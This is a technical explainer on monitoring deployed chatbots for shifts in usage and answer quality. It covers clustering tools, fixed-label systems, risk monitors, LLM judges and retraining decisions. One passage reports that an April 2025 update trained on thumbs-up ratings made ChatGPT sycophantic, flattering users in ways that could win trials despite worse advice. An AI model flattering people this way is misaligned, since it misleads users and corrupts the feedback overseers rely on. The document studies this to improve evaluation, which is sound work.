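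Clustering can show that CVs are repeatedly flagged by mistake, which is hard to tell from a single CV. These mistakes could make a seasonal rise in job applications look like a rise in misuse.

The comparison treats Claude's concern scores as correct. On the 200 conversations that people also scored, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with theirs, which is good but leaves room for error. If Claude and the classifiers overlook the same kind of harm, the comparison will not detect it.

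Clio can also find misuse that no single conversation shows. It grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them.

### Shifts that the counts have shown

The largest published series of fixed-category counts covers ChatGPT. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% between mid-2024 and mid-2025, while the share about writing fell from 36% to 24%.

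A category's share of messages can fall while its volume grows. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of OpenAI's research, reports that messages unrelated to work rose from about half of the total in June 2024 to 73% in July 2025. Work messages still more than tripled over that period because total use grew so fast. An operator who looked only at shares might test work tasks less just as more people were relying on them. The number of people a failure can hurt depends on volume, so the operator should track both volume and share.

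In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that 7.8% of messages involved making, analysing or finding images and other media. OpenAI links the growth in this share to its April release of a new image generator, but the share had been rising since the start of the year, so the release may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends the series to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If programmers moved their work from ChatGPT to Codex, the programming share in this series would fall even while programming with OpenAI's models grew. An operator that monitors each of its products separately can likewise mistake a move between products for a decline in that kind of use.

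Anthropic (2026) found shorter cycles in its June Economic Index report. Personal use made up around 35% of chatbot and office-agent conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and fell sharply on the 16th. The June report used a new system that samples conversations every day. Earlier reports each used a single seven-day sample, which could not have shown whether such a spike would last.

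A category can deserve attention even when nothing has shifted. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025 and found that health was the leading topic on mobile phones in every month. A drift alarm would not have flagged this, but the count led Microsoft to look more closely. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah) then studied more than half a million conversations about health from January 2026.

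All of these categories are broad, so an operator who wants to follow dose questions has to give them a category of their own.

### ProxyDrift's 21 dimensions

The alignment score from Levit and colleagues at Microsoft is part of ProxyDrift, a larger system they described in August 2026. ProxyDrift uses fixed labels to compare live traffic with test sets. Privacy rules stop Microsoft's developers from reading what people ask Copilot in its office software, so an LLM labels each session inside a protected environment, and only the labels leave it.

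Each session gets labels on 21 dimensions.

| Group | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and style | 6 | Kind of request (25 values), formality |
| Tone | 3 | Sentiment, urgency |
| Expected output | 5 | File format, length |
| Content | 3 | Subject (21 values), embedded code or data |
| Measured without an LLM | 4 | Word count, language |

The LLM also rates its confidence in each label and can answer "unknown", so it need not force every prompt into a category.

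To find labels that the LLM applied inconsistently, the team had it write three prompts to fit each of 450 sets of labels, then label those prompts afresh. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average mismatch between the original and new labels was 0.282. The LLM repeatedly confused the same values, so the team merged some, split others and rewrote the definitions. The mismatch then fell to 0.158, though the LLM still tended to label prompts written to express rare emotions, such as curiosity, as "neutral". This test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so it would not detect that the LLM misunderstands "urgent" if it does so in the same way when writing and when labelling.

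### From 21 comparisons to one score

ProxyDrift computes the alignment score separately for each dimension, shuffling the test set's shares 50,000 times to find the average distance expected by chance. If 80% of real requests are for spreadsheets, 10% for text documents and 10% for slides, while the test set has 60%, 20% and 20%, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.19. Shuffling sometimes puts the 60% under documents or slides, which raises the average distance to 0.42. The alignment score is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.56. Negative scores count as 0.

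This calibration fails when the test set holds equal numbers of each kind of request. Shuffling then changes nothing, so the alignment is 0 however close the real traffic is to an even split. Testers often balance categories deliberately, so an operator should check the raw distance before taking a low score as a sign of serious mismatch.

The 21 dimensions overlap. Prompts with many words also have many characters, so a change in length would count twice in a simple average. ProxyDrift measures the overlap with mutual information, which is how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about another. It takes the dimensions in order, starting with those that experts consider important and whose labels vary most. For each one, it adds up the fraction of its uncertainty that each earlier dimension removes. If that total is r, ProxyDrift multiplies the dimension's weight by

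g = max(0, 1 − 0.8r)

Suppose three equally important dimensions have alignments of 0.3 (kind of request), 0.9 (character count) and 0.9 (word count). The simple average is 0.70. If the character count removes 75% of the uncertainty about the word count, and the kind of request is unrelated to either, the word count's weight falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. The weighted average is then (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9)/2.4 = 0.65, which is lower because the second measure of length counts for less.

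A rise in medical questions changes only one of the 21 values on one of the 21 dimensions, so an operator worried about safety should watch the separate figures ProxyDrift reports for each value.

### Writing test prompts from the measured mix

ProxyDrift can also build a new test set that follows the measured mix. The simplest way is to draw each label independently, in proportion to its share of real traffic. That gives the right shares of legal documents and casual requests, but too many casual requests for legal documents.

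Levit and colleagues therefore use a Chow–Liu tree, a method from 1968, which links the 21 dimensions into a branching structure with no loops. It chooses the set of links with the highest total mutual information. The sampler draws a value for one central dimension and then works outwards along the links. If it has drawn "legal document" and the next dimension is formality, it draws from the formality labels seen on real legal documents. An LLM then writes a prompt that fits all the labels.

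With few records, apparent links can be accidental. The method therefore weakens links that rest on little data by blending each pattern with the linked dimension's overall shares. The weight on the overall shares is the square root of the p-value from a chi-square test, so they count for 20% at p = 0.04 and 50% at p = 0.25. When a value has fewer records than the linked dimension has categories, the sampler uses the overall shares alone. This prevents false patterns but makes rare requests look generic. If only three sessions in a week involved an unusual request, the synthetic version would take the linked labels, such as tone or length, from traffic in general.

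The team compared three sets with requests to create Excel files from 2 to 8 April 2026.

| Test set | Alignment with production |
|---|---|
| Old hand-made set | 0.284 |
| Synthetic, each label drawn independently | 0.897 |
| Synthetic, drawn with the tree | 0.917 |

The 0.917 is high partly because the sampler drew its labels from the same production shares that the score compared them with. Even independent draws reached 0.897. The score compares one dimension at a time, so it cannot measure whether the tree achieves its purpose of producing realistic combinations. A harder test would sample from one week's shares and compare the result with a later week. The experiment also used labels from before the round-trip improvements. The 0.284 is the most informative figure because the old set had no built-in advantage. Its makers had aimed to cover the product's functions, not to match how often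 people used them.

More importantly, Copilot's work scored lower on the synthetic set. On a scale from 1 to 5, an LLM judge gave it an average accuracy of 3.71, compared with 4.29 on the old set. Reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44, and the average drop over all five criteria was about 0.3. Levit and colleagues conclude that conventional test sets inflate scores. An operator who relied on the old set would probably overestimate how well the product served its users.

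The two sets also differ in who wrote them. An LLM wrote the synthetic prompts, and it might leave out details that a real user would give. In a check with 100 human and 100 synthetic prompts, another LLM told them apart only 54% of the time, or 65% when it had a list of telltale signs. The synthetic prompts therefore look fairly natural, but they may not be as difficult as real ones. Judging Copilot's answers to a sample of real prompts inside the protected environment would show whether 3.71 is close to the truth.

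### The Excel repair

ProxyDrift can also connect labels with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one set of 5,293 rated interactions, prompts labelled as frustrated got a thumbs-down 93% of the time (z = −7.5 for satisfaction). Requests for summaries got a thumbs-up 51% of the time, compared with 27% overall. Frustration is strongly associated with a thumbs-down but doesn't necessarily cause it, since an earlier bad answer may have frustrated the user.

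The team then applied the method to 2,346 questions about Excel files. They gave each question four yes/no labels for whether answering it required formulas, filters or sorting, charts, or cell styling. Of the questions, 29.5% had received a thumbs-down. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 26.8% positive for this set, apparently because it switches the rates for the two sets.) On half of the data, they tested whether questions with each label drew complaints more often than average.

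| Label | z for excess complaints | Held-out complaints fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Filters or sorting | 1.77 | 2 of 5 |
| Formulas | 1.49 | 3 of 5 |
| Charts | 1.15 | 1 of 5 |
| Cell styling | 0.57 | 2 of 5 |

The team inspected how Copilot received workbooks and found that the software dropped some information to save space. They restored the formulas, the state of filters and sorting, the data-validation rules and the structure of merged cells. They then took five complaints per label from the other half of the data and checked whether the new version would have satisfied the user. It would have in eight of the 20 cases.

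None of the four warning signals reached 1.96, the usual threshold for a single test, let alone the 2.5 that a Bonferroni correction for four tests requires. All four pointed in the same direction, which is mild evidence of a real problem, but the same question can have several labels, so the signals are not independent. The rechecks are even less precise. With three successes out of five, the true repair rate for formulas could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

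The recheck also covered only questions that the model had answered badly. A language model can give a better answer on a second attempt by chance, so the team should have rerun the old version on the same 20 questions. They should also have checked some questions whose answers users had liked, in case the longer input made those answers worse.

There is stronger support for the repair than these numbers. A model that never receives a formula cannot reliably explain it, and on public spreadsheet tests, accuracy rose by 55.6 percentage points for questions about formulas and 50.0 for those about filters and sorting. The labels helped engineers decide where to look, and the engineers then found a fault they could understand. The episode supports using descriptions to guide an investigation, but it involved no measured change in traffic, and Copilot may have handled these questions badly from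 the start.

### When the labelling model changes

A labeller's mistakes distort counts in the same way as a verifier's, and false positives distort the counts of rare categories most. The labelling model can also change over a long series. Tamkin and colleagues planned to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models to strengthen its privacy protections, and each upgrade may change which label a borderline conversation gets.

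Suppose the old labeller puts 10.0% of last week's conversations under "health" and the new one puts 12.3% of this week's there, an apparent rise of 2.3 percentage points. If the operator also runs the new labeller on last week's conversations and gets 12.0%, then 2.0 points of the rise came from the change of labeller and 0.3 from a change in usage. An operator who cannot keep old conversations should run both labellers on new traffic for a few weeks before switching off the old one.

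A company that rents its labelling model may not know when the model changes. To check, it can keep a fixed set of a few thousand prompts and relabel them every week. Users cannot affect those labels, so any change beyond normal random variation must come from the labeller. The prompts should resemble live traffic, and the company should refresh them periodically, overlapping the old and new sets. It should treat changes to the labelling prompt, the list of categories or the sampling method the same way as a change of model.

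### What privacy thresholds hide

Minimum cluster sizes protect users' privacy by hiding anything that only a few people do, including rare misuse. Suppose a tool hides every cluster with fewer than 100 conversations and the operator samples 250,000, about the size of each study in Anthropic's pilot. The tool would then hide any use below 0.04% of traffic. On a service with a million conversations a day, a harmful use could reach nearly 400 conversations a day without being detected. It could triple from 25 to 75 conversations in the sample and stay hidden. When it reached 100, it would look new even if it had been growing for months.

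A larger sample helps, since 100 conversations are only 0.004% of 2.5 million, but Clio still has to form a separate cluster for the harmful use. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a harmful activity can end up under a label that mostly describes something else. After outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person, the company said it would substantially raise its minimum cluster sizes. This change will protect users better, but it will also hide a larger number of rare uses.

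Requiring each category to include a minimum number of accounts keeps one customer's script from looking like a trend, but it also hides a single person who spends weeks asking how to make a poison.

Fixed categories also leave some properties of a conversation unrecorded. For example, none of ProxyDrift's 21 dimensions records whether a request is harmful. Developers outside the protected environment see only the labels, so if they add a category for dose questions today, they can count last month's dose questions only if the original conversations are still stored inside that environment.

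Anthropic deals with the conflict by running Clio differently for safety work. According to Tamkin and colleagues, these runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Outside researchers and most employees therefore see results that leave out the rarest uses. Even the safety runs find only patterns that many conversations share. A single conversation in which a user obtains instructions for a dangerous poison will not form a cluster, so the operator also needs a classifier that checks each conversation separately.

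## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

Inputs can change without making a model's answers worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it altered ones. Only shifting the digit's position consistently raised the error rate past their limit, though it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye. The other alterations, which included blurring the digits and drawing zigzags over them, did not. A two-sample test with enough images would flag all of these alterations, most of which did little damage.

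Answers can also get worse while users keep asking for the same things. In April 2026 Anthropic explained why many users had found its Claude models less capable. One cause was a bug that made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Another was a new line in the system prompt telling Claude to be less wordy, which hurt its coding. A monitor that compared users' requests would have missed both problems. To detect harm, operators also have to measure the quality of the answers.

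### Monitoring the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a method for this, now known as risk monitoring. A loss is a number that says how bad one answer is, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk is the average loss, which in this example is simply the error rate. Let R₀ be the risk on the reference sample and Rᵢ the risk at step i after launch. The running risk is the average so far:

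R̄(t) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

The operator chooses a tolerance ε, the largest rise it is willing to accept. Nobody knows the true risks, so the operator checks a sample of answers and computes an upper confidence bound U₀ on the reference risk and a lower confidence bound L(t) on the running risk. The alarm sounds when

L(t) > U₀ + ε

Suppose the reference error rate is 5.15%, its upper bound U₀ is 5.5% and the tolerance is one percentage point. The alarm sounds once L(t), the lower confidence bound on the running error rate, exceeds 6.5%. As with the sequential tests on inputs, L(t) must hold at all steps simultaneously, so that the operator can check it daily. If U₀ is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, and L(t) is ever wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee allows traffic to keep changing, but it requires independent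 examples, and repeated prompts from one customer are not independent.

The running risk responds slowly to a late change because it averages over the whole period since launch. If a model errs on 5% of prompts for 300 days and on 15% afterwards, its running error rate takes another 300 days to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe starting a new test at every step, as in the betting methods for inputs. This guarantees a minimum average run length instead of limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

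### Few human labels and many from a language model

Risk monitoring needs someone to establish the right answer, and people are slow and expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add a second language model that labels many more prompts. At each step the method estimates the error rate as

estimate = η · A + H − η · B

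A is the error rate based on the language model's labels for prompts that people haven't labelled. Both people and the language model label a few other prompts, on which H is the error rate based on people's labels and B is the rate based on the model's. The difference between H and B shows how far off the model's error rate is on those prompts. If A is 6%, H is 10% and B is 7%, the model's labels understate the error rate by three points. With η = 1, adding those three points to A gives a corrected estimate of 9%.

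The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the language model's labels. When η is 0, the method uses only human labels. Zhang and colleagues reset η at every step based on how closely the language model's labels agreed with the human labels over the previous 60 steps. The estimate is right on average even if the language model's labels are inaccurate, as long as the prompts people label are a random sample of current traffic.

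The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered questions from public tests of general knowledge, common sense and medicine. At each step the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got them wrong. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, while one that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

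That gain is modest, since by step 500 the monitor had used 7,500 machine labels to save about 30 human ones. A stronger labelling model helped more. The average alarm came at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, which cut the wait after step 280 by about a third relative to true labels alone. The shift was severe, because the researchers picked questions that the deployed model could not answer. Their default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. A milder decline or a stricter limit on false alarms would mean a longer wait.

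Machine labels can even delay the alarm. With η = 1, the estimate for a single step can fall anywhere between −1 and 2, while a true error rate lies between 0 and 1. The wider range loosens the confidence bound, so the labelling model must agree with people often enough to compensate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a related result that such a correction saves at most half the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit may apply when a laboratory monitors its best model, because it may have no better judge available.

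Monitoring without human labels is riskier. In an experiment on increasingly noisy images, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no new labels never raised one. Monitors without new labels rely on an assumption about how well a stand-in such as the model's own confidence tracks its errors, and an operator cannot check that assumption without labels.

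### Splitting a rise in errors by cause

An overall error rate can rise because users ask more of the questions that the model finds hard, or because the model now answers the same kinds of question worse. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give a formula that separates the two. For slices that don't overlap and together cover all traffic, it becomes

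change in error rate = Σ (qₖ − pₖ) · eₖ + Σ qₖ · (e′ₖ − eₖ)

Here pₖ and qₖ are slice k's shares of the reference sample and of live traffic, and eₖ and e′ₖ are the model's old and new error rates on that slice. The first sum is the effect of the new mix of inputs, and the second is the effect of worse answers within each slice.

Suppose the general assistant errs on 20% of dose questions and 5% of everything else. When dose questions rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, the overall error rate goes from 5.15% to 5.45%. The table compares this case with two others.

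| Case | Dose share | Errors on doses | Errors on the rest | Overall errors | Due to mix | Due to answers | Wrong dose answers per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample | 1% | 20% | 5% | 5.15% | | | 2,000 |
| More dose questions | 3% | 20% | 5% | 5.45% | +0.30 | 0 | 6,000 |
| More dose questions, answered worse | 3% | 30% | 5% | 5.75% | +0.30 | +0.30 | 9,000 |
| More dose questions, other answers better | 3% | 20% | 4.6% | 5.06% | +0.30 | −0.39 | 6,000 |

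None of these changes would set off an alarm with a tolerance of one percentage point. In the last row, the overall error rate falls even though the number of wrong dose answers triples. Lowering the tolerance would not help much, because an operator would need about 87,000 checked answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5.15% to 5.45%.

Checking only a named slice, such as dose questions, reveals the problem with far fewer labels. With about 290 checked dose answers from each period, the operator has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate on dose questions from 20% to 30%. The operator has to select those answers deliberately, because a random sample of live traffic would need nearly 10,000 prompts to include 290 dose questions.

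The operator can also change the loss to reflect harm. If a wrong dose counts as 1 and any other mistake as 0.01, the rise in dose questions alone multiplies the risk by 2.6. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a version of their test for relative increases, which suits such a loss. With this weighting, about 4,000 randomly chosen answers from each period would usually be enough to detect the change. The operator must still know beforehand that dose questions are dangerous.

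The split between the effect of the mix and the effect of worse answers is partly a convention, because it depends on the order of calculation. The formula applies the new mix first and the new error rates second. In the third row of the table, reversing that order attributes 0.50 points to the mix and 0.10 to worse answers, because some of the decline comes from the two changes together. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in performance among several causes so that the parts always add up to the total. However, its method requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and an operator seldom has one for users' prompts.

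The result also depends on how finely the operator slices the inputs. Suppose half the dose questions in the reference sample concern adults and half concern children, and the model gets 10% of the adult questions and 30% of the child questions wrong. If all of this week's dose questions concern children, the error rate on dose questions rises from 20% to 30%, even though the model answers both kinds as well as before. With a single slice for dose questions, the formula would attribute the increase to worse answers. Separate slices for adults and children would show that only the mix had changed.

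### Inputs that the reference sample lacks

To compute the effect of the new mix, an operator needs to know how well the model used to answer each kind of live prompt. For questions about a drug approved last week there is no such record. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the gap by comparing old and new performance only on inputs that are common in both samples. They define a shared distribution S, whose density at x is proportional to

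p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of the reference and live inputs. If either is close to zero, so is the shared density. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss on input x before and after the shift. The rise in risk then splits into three terms:

(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

E_P, E_Q and E_S are averages over reference, live and shared inputs. The first term is large when live traffic contains more of the familiar inputs that the model always handled poorly. The second is large when the model does worse on the same inputs than it did before, and the third is large when it does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the reference data. Questions about the new drug would raise the third term.

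The method can't sample from S directly, so it reweights the reference and live inputs. It trains a classifier to tell the two apart, as in the classifier two-sample test. If the two samples are the same size, each reference input gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it is live, and each live input gets a weight equal to the probability that it is from the reference sample. A prompt that names the new drug is easy to recognize as live, so it gets little weight in the second term.

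Cai and colleagues tested this on census records, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The researchers had withheld people's level of education, which differs between the two states, and the method attributed a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to the second term. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under. It was 66% accurate on the whole population, which the method attributed mainly to the third term, and including all ages in the training data raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

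The three cases support the idea that different causes need different repairs. But the researchers created these shifts themselves and knew what the method should find. Whether someone is employed also has a definite answer, whereas a chatbot's operator needs people or a judge model to assess answers from both periods before computing any of these terms.

### Finding the slice that got worse

The formulas so far help an operator who already has slices to compare. SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, searches for an affected subgroup. The operator specifies the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance that matter. SHIFT uses half the data to find a subgroup whose performance seems to have dropped and the other half to test whether the drop is real. It runs separate tests for drops caused by a new mix of inputs and drops caused by worse predictions.

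A model that predicted which patients would return to hospital lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy when researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. It lost 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the most likely explanation, and the researchers then found that these visits were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected this, the drop due to the changed mix of patients was no longer significant. They could not have identified the affected subgroup or the likely cause from the average loss alone.

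SHIFT could still miss the dose questions. Its simulations used a minimum subgroup of 5% of the data, and dose questions make up at most 3% in the example. With 8,000 records from each side, it found a subgroup with worse predictions in 56% of runs, which is better than the 6% for maximum mean discrepancy but not reliable. The explanations also require named variables. For text, Singh and colleagues suggest specifying concepts in advance, which an operator could do with predicates or labelled categories. The operator could then use descriptions of the prompts to explain a loss of quality as well as a change in traffic.

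### Thumbs, complaints and judges

Most chatbot operators have few verified answers, so they rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as user ratings. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer, not whether it was right, and someone who asks about a drug dose usually can't tell when the reply is wrong. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI suspects contributed to the problem along with other changes. OpenAI also used such ratings to compare new models with old ones in trials with users. A model that flatters people can score well in these trials even if its advice is worse.

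Ratings also depend on the mix of requests. Microsoft's Copilot users, for example, rated summaries far more favourably than other work, so a rise in requests for summaries would lift the overall thumbs-up rate even if no answer improved. To remove this effect, the operator can apply the same formula with the thumbs-up rate in each slice in place of the error rate.

Users can report problems nobody thought to test for, but their complaints are hard to interpret. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude in early March 2026 and at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. Each fault affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Separate counts for each slice, such as each product and model version, might have made the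 pattern clearer if the slices matched the faults.

Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that, during an earlier set of bugs, its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported as feedback. Complaints therefore influence which failures engineers can study. People who complain are not a random sample of users, so a correction based on their conversations would be biased too.

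LLM judges can assess every answer, including those that users never rate. However, their mistakes matter more when the mix of prompts changes, and some corrections for those mistakes stop working. Suppose a judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Its flags are correct 46% of the time on ordinary prompts with a 5% error rate, and 80% of the time on dose questions with a 20% error rate. If an operator assumed that a given verdict implied the same chance of error on both kinds of prompt, they would estimate the error rate on dose questions at 10%, half its true value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* identifies this assumption as the weak point of several corrections. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the judge's recall and false positive rate instead, and it gives the correct 20% here.

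But that estimator also fails if the judge is worse at recognizing errors in new material. If it catches only 40% of wrong answers about doses, the corrected figure is about 9%. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that judges do get worse. The judges were fairly small models trained to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics problems, using answers from older models. Every judge was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so harder material cannot explain the whole loss. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. A leading general model might lose less accuracy, but an operator should test that on its own traffic.

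A judge can also change when its provider updates it. As with a labelling model, the operator can detect this by rescoring a fixed set of examples. Li uses human-labelled examples, called anchors, to determine whether the judge or the product caused a drop in scores. In one test, Li gave a judge stricter instructions partway through a stream. With 200 anchors, and one anchor scored for every five live items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The method can fail if rescoring the anchors reveals the change too slowly. In another test, which artificially shifted the judge's scores, Li used 50 anchors and scored them a quarter as often. The method then identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

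Anchors cannot show that an unchanged judge is failing on new inputs. For example, anchors that predate a drug's approval won't mention the drug, so the judge's scores on them will stay steady even if it assesses answers about that drug badly. To find this kind of failure, the operator needs people to check a random sample of the new prompts, with extra labels for slices where a wrong answer could injure someone.

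## What shift measurements contribute to retraining

When a model answers new kinds of prompts badly, an obvious remedy is to train it on more prompts like them. Shift measurements might help an operator decide when this is worth doing and which prompts to use. The most direct test on real chatbot prompts is LENS ("LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift"), for which Seegmiller and Preum measured shift in WildChat.

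### How LENS compares models

Seegmiller and Preum kept WildChat's English conversations, removed repeated prompts and used only the first prompt and answer of each conversation, which left about 479,000 pairs. They divided the pairs by time, user group and place. The time split has 12 equal batches, which they call months. The user groups are based on how early people first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day. The places are nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

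Each of the 192 settings compares two models on 100 test prompts. Both start from the same base model and learn from the answers that OpenAI's models gave in WildChat. The matched model learns from prompts from the same source as the test prompts, such as California, and the mismatched model from prompts from another source, such as Tokyo. GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie. The researchers trained 81 mismatched models, one for each combination of three base models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and 27 mismatched training sets, and made 57,600 comparisons.

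| Split | Settings | MAUVE (lower means more shift) | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The published outcomes add up to slightly less than 100%.)

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of these comparisons that the mismatched models lost, not a 73% drop in quality. The judge recorded which answer was better but not by how much, so a model could lose most comparisons with answers that were only slightly worse.

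The gap over time is small. The model with newer data won about 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. If an operator ran one such test on 100 prompts, the seven-point gap between wins and losses would have a margin of error of about 18 points. The operator would need about 1,200 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The gap in the time split is small partly because the matched model learned from every month up to the test month. When the test prompts came from month 7 and the older model had learned from months 0 to 3, about half of the matched model's training prompts came from those same early months. The comparison is realistic, since a laboratory that adds new prompts to its old ones would do much the same. But in the other two splits, the training sets came from entirely different groups or places, which makes a larger gap more likely.

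### Why the size of a shift does not predict the damage

An operator cannot convert a MAUVE score, which compares how two sets of prompts are spread across clusters, into an expected loss rate. User groups differed less than time periods by MAUVE, yet their loss rate was about twice as high. Places differed far more than user groups but had almost the same loss rate. The shift from Tokyo's prompts to California's had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the mismatched model lost 77% of comparisons, compared with 44% for time. The design accounts for some of this contrast, so the results don't prove that a change of users does more harm than the passage of time.

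Within the time split, both the measured shift and the loss rate tended to grow as the training data aged, but the operator already knows the data's age and could use it to predict the loss rate. There was little variation to predict among user groups, where loss rates typically differed from their average by about four points. With 100 prompts per setting, chance alone would produce a difference of about three points.

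The loss rates of 87% and 88% are surprisingly high for pairs of models that share a base model and learned from the same kind of answers. Near-duplicate prompts may be part of the explanation, though this is inferred from the study's design and the researchers didn't test it. They removed exact duplicates, but they don't report keeping each user's prompts entirely in either the training set or the test set. They also noticed that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. A matched model could therefore have trained on near-copies of its test prompts, an advantage that would disappear on new requests from the same group.

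Another weakness is that GPT-4o was the only judge. Its instructions were to ignore the order of the answers, but the paper does not report swapping them, so a preference for whichever answer came first could have inflated the losses. Such a preference is unlikely to explain the losses fully, because the same judge gave much more even results for time.

One of the paper's sample prompts from Paris is in French, so language may also account for some of the difference between places. The models were small, and each was trained in a single pass over at most 10,000 examples. A leading general model has been trained on far more varied prompts, so it would probably lose less performance. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model for its own users.

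LENS tests whether matching prompts help, but not whether a shift measurement can select them. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and noticed that later ones tended to be longer, with more instructions about format. They did not train a model on prompts chosen for those properties. A follow-up could train three models on equal numbers of recent prompts, one on prompts chosen at random, one on those with the highest outlier scores, and one on prompts from named slices with poor answers. Comparing the three on the next month's prompts would show whether describing a shift improves the choice of training data. Each LENS training run took about two hours on one graphics processor, so the training would need little compute.

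### When retraining is worth its cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a trade-off between two costs. Let c be the cost of retraining once, including staff time and testing, e the cost of one wrong answer, and N the number of answers per period. If the operator retrains R times, and errₜ is the error rate in period t, then

total cost = eN · (α · R + Σ errₜ), where α = c / (eN)

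The ratio α expresses the cost of retraining in the same units as the error rate. Suppose an assistant answers seven million prompts a week, a wrong answer costs 10 cents, and retraining costs $70,000. Then eN is $700,000 and α is 0.1. Retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for more than ten weeks.

Suppose that retraining only improves answers about medicine doses, which make up 3% of prompts, and cuts their error rate from 20% to 10%. That prevents 21,000 wrong answers a week. If each wrong answer costs 10 cents, the operator saves $2,100 a week and recovers the cost of retraining after 33 weeks. If each costs $10, the operator recovers it in under three days. This calculation requires the affected prompts' share of traffic, their error rate and the harm per error. The operator can estimate the share by counting labelled prompts, but can't get any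 of the three from a distance between two samples.

Regol and colleagues also give an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

R ≤ T − √(α / L)

Here L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. If models trained a week apart never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, and α is 0.1, the limit over ten weeks is 10 − √(0.1/0.001) = 0, so the operator should not retrain at all. The limit is loose, and retraining often stops being worthwhile well before it.

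Their own method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of possible future ones from inputs that include the model's age and statistics about the shift. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. A shift therefore informs the decision but does not trigger retraining by itself.

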